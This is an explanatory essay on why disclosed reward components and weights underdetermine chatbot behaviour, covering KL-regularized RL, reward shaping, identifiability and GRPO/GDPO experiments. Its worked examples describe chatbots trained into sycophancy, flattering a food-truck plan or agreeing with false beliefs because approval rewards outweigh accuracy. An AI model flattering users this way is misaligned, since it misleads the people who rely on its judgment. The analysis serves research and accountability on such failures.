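# Why disclosed reward components and weights underdetermine chatbot behavior

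## What a list of reward components and weights tells an outsider

Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on large language models, which developers first train on huge collections of text to predict what comes next. After this stage, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions, follow instructions or decline dangerous requests. Developers train it to do these things in a second stage, called post-training. They train it on examples of good responses, then score responses it generates and adjust it to make high-scoring ones more likely. Engineers call these scores rewards. A developer usually combines several, perhaps one for factual correctness and another for how much users like the response, and gives each a weight, a number that sets how much it counts.

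If a company publishes its chatbot's reward components and weights, an outsider can learn something about the developer's aims, but rather little about what the chatbot will do when someone asks it to judge a business plan. Two chatbots with the same published components and weights could behave quite differently.

### How post-training works

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a typical training sequence. The company takes a model that has only learned to predict text and fine-tunes it on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by existing models. The result is called the base policy because reinforcement learning, the scoring stage, starts from it. Researchers use "policy" to mean the chatbot viewed as a rule that gives each possible response a probability.

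Reinforcement learning repeats the same steps for each batch of prompts. The policy generates responses to each prompt by sampling at random from its probabilities. Each reward component, or separate signal, then scores each response. Some components are simple programs, such as a check that the answer to a mathematics problem matches the known one. Others are reward models, which are trained to score responses, usually from people's choices between pairs of responses. The developer multiplies each score by its reward weight and adds the products into one total. An optimizer then uses the totals to make small changes to the model, so that responses with high totals become more likely and those with low totals become less likely.

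Many published recipes include one more term, a penalty for moving far from the base policy. For each sampled response, the developer compares the probability under the current policy with the probability under the base policy, and averages the logarithm of the ratio. That average, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two policies agree and grows as they part. Training then pursues

average reward − (1/β) × divergence from the base policy,

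where β is the optimization strength. With a small β the penalty dominates and the chatbot stays close to where it began. With a large β it travels a long way for a little more reward. (Some papers use the letter for the multiplier on the penalty itself, which runs the other way.) Developers add the penalty because every scorer has flaws. A policy free to go anywhere may well land on strange text that a flawed scorer happens to rate highly, and the base policy, which at least writes like a person, serves as an anchor.

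In most writing about AI, "weights" means a model's parameters, the billions of numbers inside it that training adjusts, and an "open-weight" model is one whose parameters anyone can download. Reward weights are a handful of numbers that people choose, and they are not part of the model. A company can release all of a chatbot's parameters and keep its reward weights secret, or the other way round.

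### An invented disclosure

Suppose a developer publishes the following, and suppose every word of it is true.

| Reward component | Reward weight |
|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.5 |
| Safety | 0.2 |
| Instruction-following | 0.2 |
| User approval | 0.1 |

This looks reassuring. Correctness counts five times as much as approval, so one might expect a chatbot that would rather be right than liked.

For example, a user might ask for an opinion on their plan to put all their savings into a food truck. A candid response points out that the sales forecast is far too high, while a flattering one calls the plan brilliant and the forecast realistic. We assume that every scorer gives a number between 0 and 1, and that both responses get 1 for safety and instruction-following. We also assume that the candid response gets 1 for correctness and 0.3 for approval, and the flattering one gets 0.4 for correctness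 and 0.9 for approval. The weighted total is then 0.93 for the candid response and 0.69 for the flattering one, so the candid response scores well ahead, as the list led us to expect.

But the list did not give the scale of each score. Reward models that learn from pairs of responses produce scores on no fixed scale, so the approval scorer might give the candid response 1 and the flattering one 6. With approval weighted at 0.1, the totals become 1.0 for the candid response and 1.2 for the flattering one, so the flattering response now wins even though the four component names and weights are the same.

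The list also did not describe the scorers. Suppose approval is again scored from 0 to 1, and the correctness scorer checks only statements it can look up, such as the price of a permit. It does not check a sales forecast or the word "brilliant", so both responses get full marks for correctness. The totals are 0.93 for the candid response and 0.99 for the flattering one. Approval's weight of 0.1 looked negligible, but approval decides which response scores higher on any prompt where the other three components score both the same. How often such ties occur depends on the prompts, which the list also leaves out. A developer who trains mostly on mathematics problems will see fewer ties than one who trains on requests for personal advice.

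The table also omits the base policy, the optimizer and the length of training. The base policy determines which responses get scored, so training has far more flattery to reward if that policy flatters in a third of its samples than if it almost never does. Many optimizers normalize rewards, which means rescaling them by their average and spread before updating the model. The published weights have a different meaning if the developer normalizes each component separately rather than only the total. The length of training, together with β, determines how far these pressures change the chatbot's behavior, and the same table could describe a run of a hundred updates or a hundred thousand.

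Disclosed facts underdetermine a chatbot's behavior when many different trained models fit them. This can happen even when no one lies or hides a component. In the example, the developer's truthful disclosure fit both a chatbot that warns the food-truck owner and one that cheers.

### Why people ask for such lists

The demand for disclosure comes largely from developers' own statements about what they do and do not optimize for, which outsiders have little means of checking. For example, OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) that it does not measure success by time spent or clicks and cares more about whether people leave having done what they came for. In the next sentence, it added that it pays attention to whether users "return daily, weekly, or monthly" as a sign that the product is useful. Return visits are different from time spent, so the statement about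 time spent does not rule out optimizing for return visits.

In January 2026, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), in which Fidji Simo announced plans to test ads, stated more flatly, "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT." It also pledged to put user trust and experience ahead of revenue. That spring, the company's Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave, included a related commitment. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) summarizes a passage headed "No other objectives" as committing the company to optimize responses for user benefit, and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". Applying this commitment requires someone to decide which time on site is beneficial.

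That summary describes an earlier version of the Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced a reorganization around five values in October 2026. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) quotes a passage from the new text that warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". That warning is compatible with the invented disclosure's positive weight on user approval if the approval scorer measures something slower than a first reaction, but the list doesn't show whether it does.

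Anthropic has made a comparable statement about Claude in *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026). It says that Claude should avoid sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of truth or sound judgment, and should not foster excessive engagement or reliance that isn't in the person's genuine interest. Claude should be "engaging" only in the way that a trusted friend is. This is a statement of intended character, and even a sincere and detailed one is an imperfect guide to behavior. Askell and colleagues concede in their preface that Claude's behavior may not always match it. OpenAI has measured a similar gap in its own models, reporting on its alignment blog that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec at a rate of 72% on the company's test suite, compared with 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for the later GPT-5.4 Thinking.

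A December 2026 memo on revenue gives readers of the January pledge a fair reason to want more than the pledge itself. *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the memo, sent to staff by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, made "time-discounted revenue" the company's leading metric. The term means expected future income converted to its present value. 凤凰网's *OpenAI筹备IPO* (2026), a Chinese-language report relaying Bloomberg, adds that Brockman told employees to focus on revenue directly and treated weekly users as a less direct proxy for it. Neither report describes revenue as a training reward, and a company can use revenue as a business metric without ever scoring a response by the money it brings in.

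A list of reward components and weights would only partly settle whether a company optimizes its chatbot for return visits, because the company can also optimize through its choice of which model to launch. OpenAI explained in 2025 that before a launch it gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their preferences between responses and their usage patterns. If the company launches whichever candidate brings people back most often, it selects for return visits even if no reward component measures them, and a complete and honest reward list would not show this. Outsiders have some reason to worry about this kind of selection. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, which summarizes New York Times reporting, one 2025 candidate became the favorite in such tests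 because users returned more frequently.

### Four questions an outsider may have

People who call for disclosure often want different things from it, and the list serves some of them much better than others.

A list of reward components is most useful to an outsider who wants to know whether a developer used a particular signal. If the list is complete and "time spent" is absent, then no component by that name scored the responses. The signal could still have been used under another name. For example, a developer could train the "user approval" scorer on records of who came back the next day, and the label would still be defensible. After its sycophantic update of April 2025, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It didn't disclose the weight, but the number would have helped only someone who knew how OpenAI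 measures long-term satisfaction. Return visits are one obvious candidate for that measure.

Predicting whether a particular behavior will increase or decrease is harder. To predict whether reinforcement learning will make a chatbot flatter people more or less than its base policy did, an outsider needs to know whether flattering responses earn higher total rewards than candid ones across the training prompts. The list names the scorers but doesn't include the scores they give. A positive weight on approval is a hint that flattery may rise, and a large weight on correctness is a hint that it may fall. In the food-truck example, the balance between them depended on the units of the scores and on what information the correctness scorer was given.

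The size of a change in behavior is even harder to predict than its direction. A regulator or a parent might care whether a chatbot endorses a bad plan in one conversation out of a thousand or in one out of three. Predicting that rate requires knowing how often the base policy endorsed bad plans and how far training moved the policy. A tenfold increase would raise a base rate of one in a thousand to one in a hundred, but a base rate of one in twenty to one in two.

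Last, the list doesn't let an outsider predict behaviors that nobody has named yet, such as an odd turn of phrase or a new way of humoring people in distress, because no one can look up the score of a behavior that no one has thought of. OpenAI also lists, among the reasons its models depart from the Model Spec, that a model can give the right outputs in training for unintended reasons and then do something unintended in situations that differ from training. Two chatbots could therefore earn identical rewards on every training prompt and still behave differently on the first unfamiliar one. OpenAI had the scorers, the weights, the prompts and the model itself when it launched the April 2025 update, and it concluded afterwards that it "can't predict every issue". Outsiders who know only the names and weights of four components are unlikely to do better.

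### The best case for the list

The list still has value, and the best argument for it comes from OpenAI, which wrote in May 2025 that the set of reward signals "and their relative weighting" shapes the behavior that emerges at the end of training. OpenAI suggested that one of its own failures arose because several changes, including a new signal from user ratings, had together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal. If developers explain a chatbot's behavior by its reward components and their weights, it seems odd to claim that the same facts are useless to everyone else. A published list would also commit the developer to specific claims, which are much easier to disprove than a statement like "We care about your long-term wellbeing". If a company listed user approval at 0.1 but trained with 0.4, a leak or an audit could expose the false statement.

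The argument is right that reward weights shape a chatbot's behavior, and disclosing them does help with record-keeping. But the weights alone don't determine the behavior, so an outsider can't predict it from them. OpenAI's engineers can change one weight, keep the scorers, prompts, base policy and optimizer the same, and observe the result. An outsider with a single list has no system on which to run that test.

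An outsider could learn more by comparing the lists for two successive versions. Suppose the developer in the invented disclosure raised the weight on user approval from 0.1 to 0.3 in its next version and stated that nothing else had changed. An outsider could reasonably expect approval scores to rise, whatever the approval scorer measures. Whether flattery would also rise depends on whether the scorer favors it. But developers seldom change one thing at a time. OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o within about a year of its launch. Each involved new post-training, and often combined many small adjustments that the company had tested separately.

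## What the mathematics of reward optimization leaves open

The food-truck example showed which of two responses would get the higher total score. But a chatbot picks its responses by probability, and the totals alone don't determine how often it gives each one. The training objective described above, average reward minus a penalty for leaving the base policy, has an exact solution that turns scores into probabilities. This solution describes the chatbot that perfect training would produce, and it still depends on several quantities that a list of components and weights leaves out.

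### The ideal solution

For any given prompt, the policy that does best on the objective gives each response the probability

new probability = base probability × exp(β × total reward) / Z.

The base probability is the chance that the base policy gives this response to this prompt. The total reward is the weighted sum of the response's scores, and β is the optimization strength. The function exp raises e (about 2.718) to the power in brackets. Z is the sum of base probability × exp(β × total reward) over every possible response to the prompt, so dividing by Z makes the new probabilities sum to one.

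In this picture, training reweights the responses the base policy already gives. If one response earns a point more than another, training multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by exp(β), which is 2.7 when β is 1 and 148 when β is 5. At β = 0 nothing changes. As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring responses. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) compare the procedure to updating a belief, with the base policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence. They also point out that maximizing reward with no penalty makes the model collapse onto a degenerate set of outputs.

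Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, gives a short proof. Take any candidate policy and work out its value on the objective. After some rearrangement, the value equals

(log Z − divergence of the candidate from the ideal policy) / β,

where the ideal policy is the one in the formula. Z depends on the base policy, the rewards and β, so the candidate can't affect it. The divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when two policies are identical. The candidate therefore does best by being the ideal policy, and no other policy ties with it. Physicists know the same expression as the Boltzmann or Gibbs distribution, and control theorists derived it in the 2000s. According to Dymetman, researchers who fine-tune language models largely rediscovered it on their own.

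In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use the formula to analyze flattery but describe the underlying problem as idealized, because it lets the probability of every response to every prompt vary freely. A real model has one set of parameters for all prompts, so a change that improves its response to one prompt also affects its responses to others. No one can compute Z for a chatbot, because there are too many possible responses to list. Reinforcement learning, which repeatedly samples and scores responses, only approximates the formula, as the deep-learning text *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains. The formula is still the best case for an outsider trying to predict behavior, because imperfect training only adds unknowns.

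### One list of weights, five chatbots

Suppose a user asks for study tips and mentions in passing that people use only a tenth of their brains. The base policy agrees with this false belief 30% of the time and corrects it 70% of the time. The developer has published two reward components, accuracy with a weight of 0.8 and user approval with a weight of 0.2. The accuracy scorer gives 1 for correcting the user and 0 for agreeing. The approval scorer gives 0 for correcting and *s* for agreeing. The total reward is therefore 0.8 for correcting and 0.2 × *s* for agreeing.

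With only two options, Z cancels out and the formula becomes a rule about odds, meaning the probability of agreeing divided by the probability of correcting:

new odds = base odds × exp(β × (reward for agreeing − reward for correcting)).

The base odds are 0.3 / 0.7, or about 0.43. If *s* is 1, the reward difference is 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6. With β = 5 the exponent is −3, and exp(−3) is about 0.05, so the odds fall to 0.021 and the trained chatbot agrees with the false belief 2.1% of the time. If *s* is 5, the difference is 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the exponent is 1, so the odds rise to 1.16 and the chatbot agrees more than half the time. The table gives these two results and three more.

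| Approval score for agreeing (*s*) | β | Base policy agrees | Trained chatbot agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 30% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 5 | 30% | 53.8% |
| 5 | 1 | 30% | 34.4% |
| 5 | 20 | 30% | 95.9% |
| 5 | 5 | 1% | 2.7% |

The published weights are 0.8 and 0.2 in every row. Rescaling the approval score reverses the direction of the change in agreement. Changing β affects only the size of that change, from a drift that few users would notice to a chatbot that almost always agrees. The last row has the same rewards and β as the second, so training multiplies the odds of agreement by the same 2.7, but the chatbot still rarely agrees because the base policy rarely did. Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that when a response either shows a behavior or doesn't, the change in the behavior's rate is proportional to the base rate times one minus the base rate, among other factors. Training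 therefore has little to amplify if the base policy almost never shows the behavior.

Publishing β along with the weights would help, but β and the weights only have meaning together. Weights of 0.8 and 0.2 with β = 5 give the same policy as weights of 4 and 1 with β = 1, because the formula multiplies the weights by β. The effect of β also depends on which model serves as the anchor. If a developer trains once with β = 5, then uses the trained model as the new base policy and trains again with the same settings, the two runs are equivalent to one run with β = 10. In the second row of the table, that would raise agreement from 53.8% to 76.0%, though the developer could truthfully report β = 5 for both runs.

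*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) states that the reward function, the base policy, and the kind and strength of the penalty jointly determine the ideal policy. The paper gives two consequences. First, training doesn't change the relative probabilities of two responses that earn equal rewards. If the scorers rate a warm correction and a curt one the same, and the base policy gave the warm one three times as often, the trained chatbot will too, at any β. Habits of tone and phrasing that no component scores can therefore come from the base policy, which the list doesn't describe. Second, when the penalty is weak, small differences in reward can have large effects. The paper's example is a penalty multiplier of 0.001, which is a β of 1,000 in the notation used here. At that strength, a reward advantage of 0.01 multiplies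 the odds by about 22,000, so a quirk in a scorer too small to see on a chart of average scores could decide nearly every response.

The example also simplifies by giving every agreeing response the same reward. In practice there are many ways to agree, and the formula compares the averages of exp(β × reward), in which a few very high scores can count for more than all the rest. Suppose that every correction earns 0.8, that 95% of agreeing responses earn 0.2, and that the most charming 5% earn 2. The average reward for agreeing is then only 0.29. With β = 1, agreement falls from 30% to 22.8%, as the averages would suggest. With β = 5, it rises to 89.7%, and almost all of it is the charming kind. An outsider who knew the average score of each behavior, which is a great deal more than the weights, could still get the direction wrong. (Shapira and colleagues express the exact condition as a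 covariance between the behavior and the exponentiated reward.)

### Two harmless signals

The same formula explains how reward components that each look harmless can together produce flattery. In the first row of the table, the reward difference is −0.6, β is 5, and the chatbot ends up agreeing with the false belief 2.1% of the time. The team now wants to add two components to this setup, one for a warm tone and one for picking up on what the user said earlier in the conversation. Neither appears to have anything to do with false beliefs. But agreeing responses tend to be a little warmer and to pick up more of what the user said, so after weighting, the tone component adds 0.35 to the reward difference and the conversation component adds 0.40.

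| Components added | Reward for agreeing minus reward for correcting | Trained chatbot agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | −0.60 | 2.1% |
| Tone | −0.25 | 10.9% |
| Conversation | −0.20 | 13.6% |
| Both | +0.15 | 47.6% |

Suppose the company won't launch a model that agrees with false beliefs in more than 15% of test conversations. One engineer trains a model with the tone signal, and it agrees in 10.9% of them. Another trains a model with the conversation signal, and it agrees in 13.6%, so both models pass. The company then trains a release with both signals, and the release agrees in 47.6%, more than three times the limit. If the company relies on the two separate tests, it will launch this model without having seen a failed test.

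Together, the two signals raise the rate of agreement from 2.1% to 47.6%. A careful reviewer who added their separate increases, 8.8 and 11.5 percentage points, might predict about 22.5%, which is less than half the true figure but still enough to stop the launch. The true figure is higher because adding rewards multiplies the odds. The tone signal multiplies the odds of agreeing by 5.8 and the conversation signal multiplies them by 7.4, for a combined factor of 42.5. A plot of agreement against reward difference is an S-shaped curve, flat near 0% and 100% and steepest at 50%. The conversation signal therefore adds only 11.5 points on its own, starting from 2.1%, but adds 36.6 points after the tone signal has raised agreement to 10.9%. A third signal adding another 0.40 would raise agreement from 47.6% to 87.0%, and a fourth would raise it only to 98.0%.

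Neither scorer in this example is faulty, and each would give the same scores without the other. The combined effect comes entirely from the step that turns rewards into probabilities, so inspecting the scorers one at a time would not reveal it. OpenAI's explanation of its sycophantic 2025 update, that several changes together weakened the main reward signal, fits this pattern. The numbers here are invented and don't estimate what happened in that update.

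A published list might show "tone, 0.1" and "conversation, 0.1" as two modest additions. Their effect depends on how much higher agreeing responses score on each, multiplied by β, and on how near the chatbot was to the flat part of the curve before the change.

### Different rewards, the same chatbot

One list of weights can fit many chatbots. Many different reward schemes can also produce exactly the same chatbot, which makes it hard to check a published list by watching what the chatbot does.

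This problem arises even in the two-option example. Suppose an outsider knows that the base policy agreed 30% of the time and measures 53.8% in the trained chatbot. From the formula, the outsider can deduce only that β times the reward difference equals 1. The approval weight could be 0.2 with scores up to 5, or 1.0 with scores up to 1. Or β could be 10 and the reward difference half as large. No number of further conversations about this prompt would distinguish these cases, because the chatbot would behave identically in all of them.

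A less obvious ambiguity comes from rewards that depend only on the prompt. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) shows that adding such a reward leaves the ideal policy unchanged. If a component gives every response to a medical question two extra points, each response's term and their sum, Z, grow by the same factor, so the bonus cancels. Adding this component to a disclosed list would therefore make the training scheme look different without changing the chatbot it describes.

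The best-known result of this kind predates chatbots and concerns reward shaping. Researchers who train software agents on a long task often add small rewards along the way, because a reward that arrives only at the end gives the agent little to learn from. These added rewards can backfire. Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, give the example of a bicycle that must travel through several stages to a goal worth 100 points, losing 1 point per move. To speed it up, the designer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. Each move forward now gains 2 points and each move back loses 1, so the bicycle scores highest by going back and forth forever without reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a real case from 1998, in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated bicycle for driving toward its goal but didn't punish it for driving away.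 It rode in circles 20 to 50 meters in radius around its starting point.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe. The designer assigns each state of the task a number, called its potential and written Φ, and pays the agent for the change in potential. The bonus for moving from state s to state s′ is

γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

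where γ, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that sets how much the next step's reward counts compared with this one's. In the bicycle problem, where γ is 1, the designer can let the potential rise by 3 with each stage. The bicycle then gains 3 points for going forward and loses 3 for going back, so a round trip earns no bonus and costs the same 2 points as before. Ng and colleagues proved that a bonus of this form never changes which policy is optimal. They also proved that any other kind of added reward may change it, unless one knows more about the task.

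Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues applied the idea to language models in *From r to Q* (2024). The state is the prompt plus the text the model has written so far, and each step adds a token, which is a word or part of one. *Length Value Model* (2026), a paper on controlling response length, explains why the bonuses cancel. In the sum over a whole response, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. If the potential is zero at the end, only the prompt's potential remains, and it is the same for every response to that prompt. A plain penalty on length doesn't cancel this way, and it changes what the model is trained to do.

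The same published entry, "user approval, 10", can therefore describe a component that leaves the ideal policy unchanged or one that rewards pleasing people. Suppose a developer adds a component that predicts the user's approval after each sentence and rewards the change in the prediction, with no discounting. The prediction starts at 0.2. A flattering response raises it to 0.7 and then to 0.9, while a candid response lowers it to 0.1 before raising it to 0.4. If the developer sets the potential (here, the prediction) to zero when the response ends, the flattering response receives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.2 and the candid one receives −0.1 + 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.2. Because the totals are equal, the component doesn't affect the ideal policy, even at a weight of 10. If the developer forgets to set the potential to zero at the end, the flattering response receives 0.7 and the candid one 0.2, and the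 component becomes an ordinary reward for pleasing people.

### Which changes leave a policy alone

In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023) set out to identify every change to a reward function that leaves the resulting policy unchanged. Which changes qualify depends on the kind of policy that training produces.

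If the policy always takes a best available action, changing the rewards doesn't affect it as long as the same actions stay best. For example, every reward can be multiplied by the same positive number. If the policy instead chooses actions with probabilities that follow an exponential formula, as in the examples above, far fewer changes leave it the same. Potential shaping still does, but multiplying the rewards doesn't. Doubling every reward in the second row of the first table has the same effect as doubling β, and it raises agreement from 53.8% to 76.0%.

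The other change permitted in the exponential case is to move reward around among the possible outcomes of an action while keeping its average the same. This makes no difference while a chatbot writes a single response, because adding a token has only one possible outcome. In a longer conversation, the user's reply is uncertain. A component that gives 1 point whenever the user says thanks leads to the same ideal policy as one that gives each response points equal to its probability of earning thanks, such as 0.5. But the two components are no longer equivalent if the developer computes those probabilities from one group of users and then trains on conversations with another group that says thanks more readily. Skalse and colleagues prove a strong form of this result, showing that rewards that are indistinguishable in one environment can differ in almost any way in another, wherever the same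 actions have different chances of leading to each outcome.

All of these results rest on assumptions that fit textbook problems better than chatbots. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states that the agent can fully observe, that later rewards count for less than earlier ones, and that the observer knows the policy exactly, as if from unlimited data. Language-model training typically doesn't discount later rewards. It also penalizes distance from a base policy, whereas the policies in the catalogue get a bonus for randomness. Treating the logarithm of the base policy's probabilities as an extra reward converts between the two, but this requires access to the base policy.

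Researchers call a reward function partially identifiable when observation narrows it down to a group of candidates but not to a single one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the intuition that "there can be multiple different reasons for doing something". They add a second difficulty, which seems to me more serious for an auditor. Inferring a reward from behavior requires a model of how rewards lead to behavior, and if that model is wrong, the inference may be wrong too. For a chatbot, the model would have to include the base policy, the optimizer and β, the same facts the outsider lacked when trying to predict behavior from the list.

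If two reward schemes lead to the same chatbot, the choice between them doesn't seem to matter to a user who only wants good answers from today's model. Skalse and colleagues make essentially this point when they say that ambiguity is harmless as long as every candidate leads to the same outcome. The choice does matter to someone who wants to know whether a company kept a promise not to reward return visits, and the chatbot's behavior alone may not show which scheme the company used. The company may also keep its reward scheme when it moves to a new base policy or new users, and schemes that used to produce the same behavior can then produce different behavior.

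### Training that stops early

The theorems above concern the policy that training would eventually reach, but developers stop long before they could be sure it had been reached. Shapira and colleagues note that PPO, a common optimizer, is designed to approximate the exponential formula when it runs close to convergence on a sufficiently flexible model. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that practical algorithms often are not guaranteed to find the best policy. Two reward schemes with the same ideal policy can therefore produce different chatbots after the same number of updates.

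Training speed depends on how much scores vary among the responses the current policy is likely to give. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) proved that when this variation is small, reward rises very slowly, even if the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly. In their theory, a reward model with perfect rankings can take arbitrarily longer to improve a policy than one that gets nearly all of them wrong. The same reward model can also work quickly on one starting policy and slowly on another. Some of the proofs assume a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for each response, but experiments with language models of up to 8 billion parameters supported the conclusions. If accuracy scores barely differ among a chatbot's likely responses and approval scores differ widely, a short training run would probably respond mostly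 to approval, whatever balance longer training would reach. Many optimizers also rescale rewards before each update, which changes these speeds.

The penalty for leaving the base policy causes further trouble because developers have to estimate it from samples. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) compared four common ways of writing it into the training code by training models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Only one of the four pushes the model, on average, in the direction that the stated objective requires. In another, the penalty's average push is zero, so in theory β has no effect, and training became unstable at several settings. A third made training collapse. The fourth, which the popular algorithm GRPO uses, trained stably but doesn't optimize its stated objective. Even if a developer published β, an outsider who put it into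 the exponential formula without knowing which version the code used could still get the wrong answer.

A model may also be unable to represent the ideal policy, however long it trains. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyzes this problem for rewards that are either 1 or 0. With a weak penalty, the ideal policy would spread its probability over all the valid responses in the same proportions as the base policy. If the model can't represent that policy, training instead pushes it toward the highest-scoring policies it can represent, which tend to repeat a few valid responses. The exponential formula would then predict more variety than the chatbot actually shows.

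Potential shaping doesn't change the ideal policy, but it can change how a model learns on the way to it. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) shows that, for algorithms that keep a running estimate of how much future reward each action will bring, adding a shaping bonus is equivalent to starting with different estimates. A badly chosen potential can make these algorithms learn much more slowly. Chatbot developers mostly use other algorithms, for which the effect depends on how the optimizer assigns credit. If the optimizer uses only the total reward for the whole response, the approval component that cancels by the end of each response has no effect at any point in training. An optimizer that credits each token separately could favor sentences that raise predicted approval for some time before it accounts for the later deduction. If a developer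 stopped training during that period, the released chatbot would be somewhat more flattering than the theorem implies.

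## Experiments that change the reward weights or the optimizer

In 2026 several research groups tested how much the optimizer and the reward weights affect what a model learns, by changing either the optimizer or a weight and keeping the other fixed. Most trained models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on rewards that a program can check, such as whether an answer is right or stays under a length limit. None measured flattery or any other trait of a chatbot's personality. But small models need so little compute that researchers can train them dozens of times with one thing changed.

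### How GRPO and GDPO turn scores into updates

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used optimizer that DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of responses, often between 4 and 16. GRPO calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's average weighted total from the response's own and dividing the result by the standard deviation of the group's totals. Training makes responses with positive advantages more likely and those with negative advantages less likely, with larger changes for advantages further from zero.

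Dividing by the spread keeps updates at a similar size whether scores run from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, but it discards information. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two responses per prompt and two rewards, each worth 0 or 1. Totals of 0 and 1, 0 and 2, or 1 and 2 all produce advantages of −0.71 and 0.71, so the update is the same whether the better response scored higher on one reward or on both.

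With two responses per prompt, the response with the higher total always receives 0.71, whatever the margin. Weights of 0.9 and 0.1 always give the same response the higher total as weights of 0.6 and 0.4, so a developer could publish either list and train the same model.

In larger groups the weights matter more, except on prompts where only one component varies. Suppose four responses to the food-truck owner all get full marks for correctness, safety and instruction-following, and their approval scores are 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. With a weight of 0.1 on approval, the totals differ from their average by 0.04, 0, 0 and −0.04. Dividing by the standard deviation of 0.033 gives advantages of 1.22, 0, 0 and −1.22. With a weight of 1.0, the differences and the standard deviation are both ten times larger, so the advantages are the same, even though approval alone determines them.

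Liu and colleagues propose an alternative, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). It centers and rescales each reward separately within the group, then multiplies each by its weight and adds the results. A final step rescales these sums across the whole batch of prompts. In the two-response example, a response that wins on both rewards gets an advantage of 1.41 before the final step, twice what it would get for winning on only one.

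The same weight also has different effects under GRPO and GDPO. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (Bai, Liu et al., 2026) shows that when GRPO adds raw rewards, each one's influence is proportional to its spread within the group. Suppose correctness has a weight of 0.5 and a spread of 0.04, because nearly all the responses are right, and approval has a weight of 0.1 and a spread of 0.3. Multiplying weight by spread gives each reward's effective weight, which describes how much it actually influences the update. Correctness gets 0.02 and approval gets 0.03, so approval counts one and a half times as much. GDPO rescales both spreads to 1, so correctness counts five times as much as approval. Computing effective weights requires the spreads, which differ from prompt to prompt and change as the model learns.

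### The same two rewards under different optimizers

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Alibaba, to call external software tools. A format reward gave 1 point if the output had the required structure and 0 otherwise. A correctness reward from −3 to 3 scored how well the model's tool calls matched the correct ones. They trained the model five times with each optimizer and averaged the results.

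| Optimizer | Correct format | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 4.74% | 17.88% |
| GRPO | 76.33% | 30.18% |
| GDPO | 80.66% | 32.81% |
| GRPO without dividing by the spread | 0% | 29.26% |

Without the division, the model learned to choose tools almost as well as under ordinary GRPO, but it never learned the format. Liu and colleagues attribute this to unstable training. I suspect the difference in scale also matters. When responses tie on correctness and differ only in format, the division scales that small difference up to full size. Without the division, it stays small beside the much larger differences in correctness. Liu and colleagues note that DeepSeek used GRPO without the division for DeepSeek-V3.2.

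The choice of optimizer doesn't always matter this much. A 3-billion-parameter version of the same model produced the correct format 81.64% of the time under GRPO and 82.23% under GDPO. Olaleye, Meribe and Adepoju (2026) trained the 1.5-billion-parameter model on a different tool-calling setup with two rewards in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*. Over seven runs, its average accuracy score on new prompts was nearly the same under GRPO (0.479) and GDPO (0.474).

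### Changing one weight

Liu and colleagues also kept the optimizer fixed and changed a weight. They trained DeepSeek-R1-7B, a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model, on competition mathematics with one reward for a correct answer and another for staying within 4,000 tokens. Before training, 85.6% of its answers to AIME, an American mathematics competition, exceeded that limit. They held the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1.0 to 0.25. They then repeated the experiment with a conditional reward, which rewarded a short answer only if it was also correct. The table shows how often AIME answers exceeded the limit after training.

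| Weight on length | GRPO | GDPO | GRPO, conditional | GDPO, conditional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2.1% | 0.2% | 29.2% | 12.3% |
| 0.75 | 2.5% | 1.5% | 38.3% | 31.9% |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | 0.8% | 43.8% | 32.1% |
| 0.25 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 51.2% | 32.8% |

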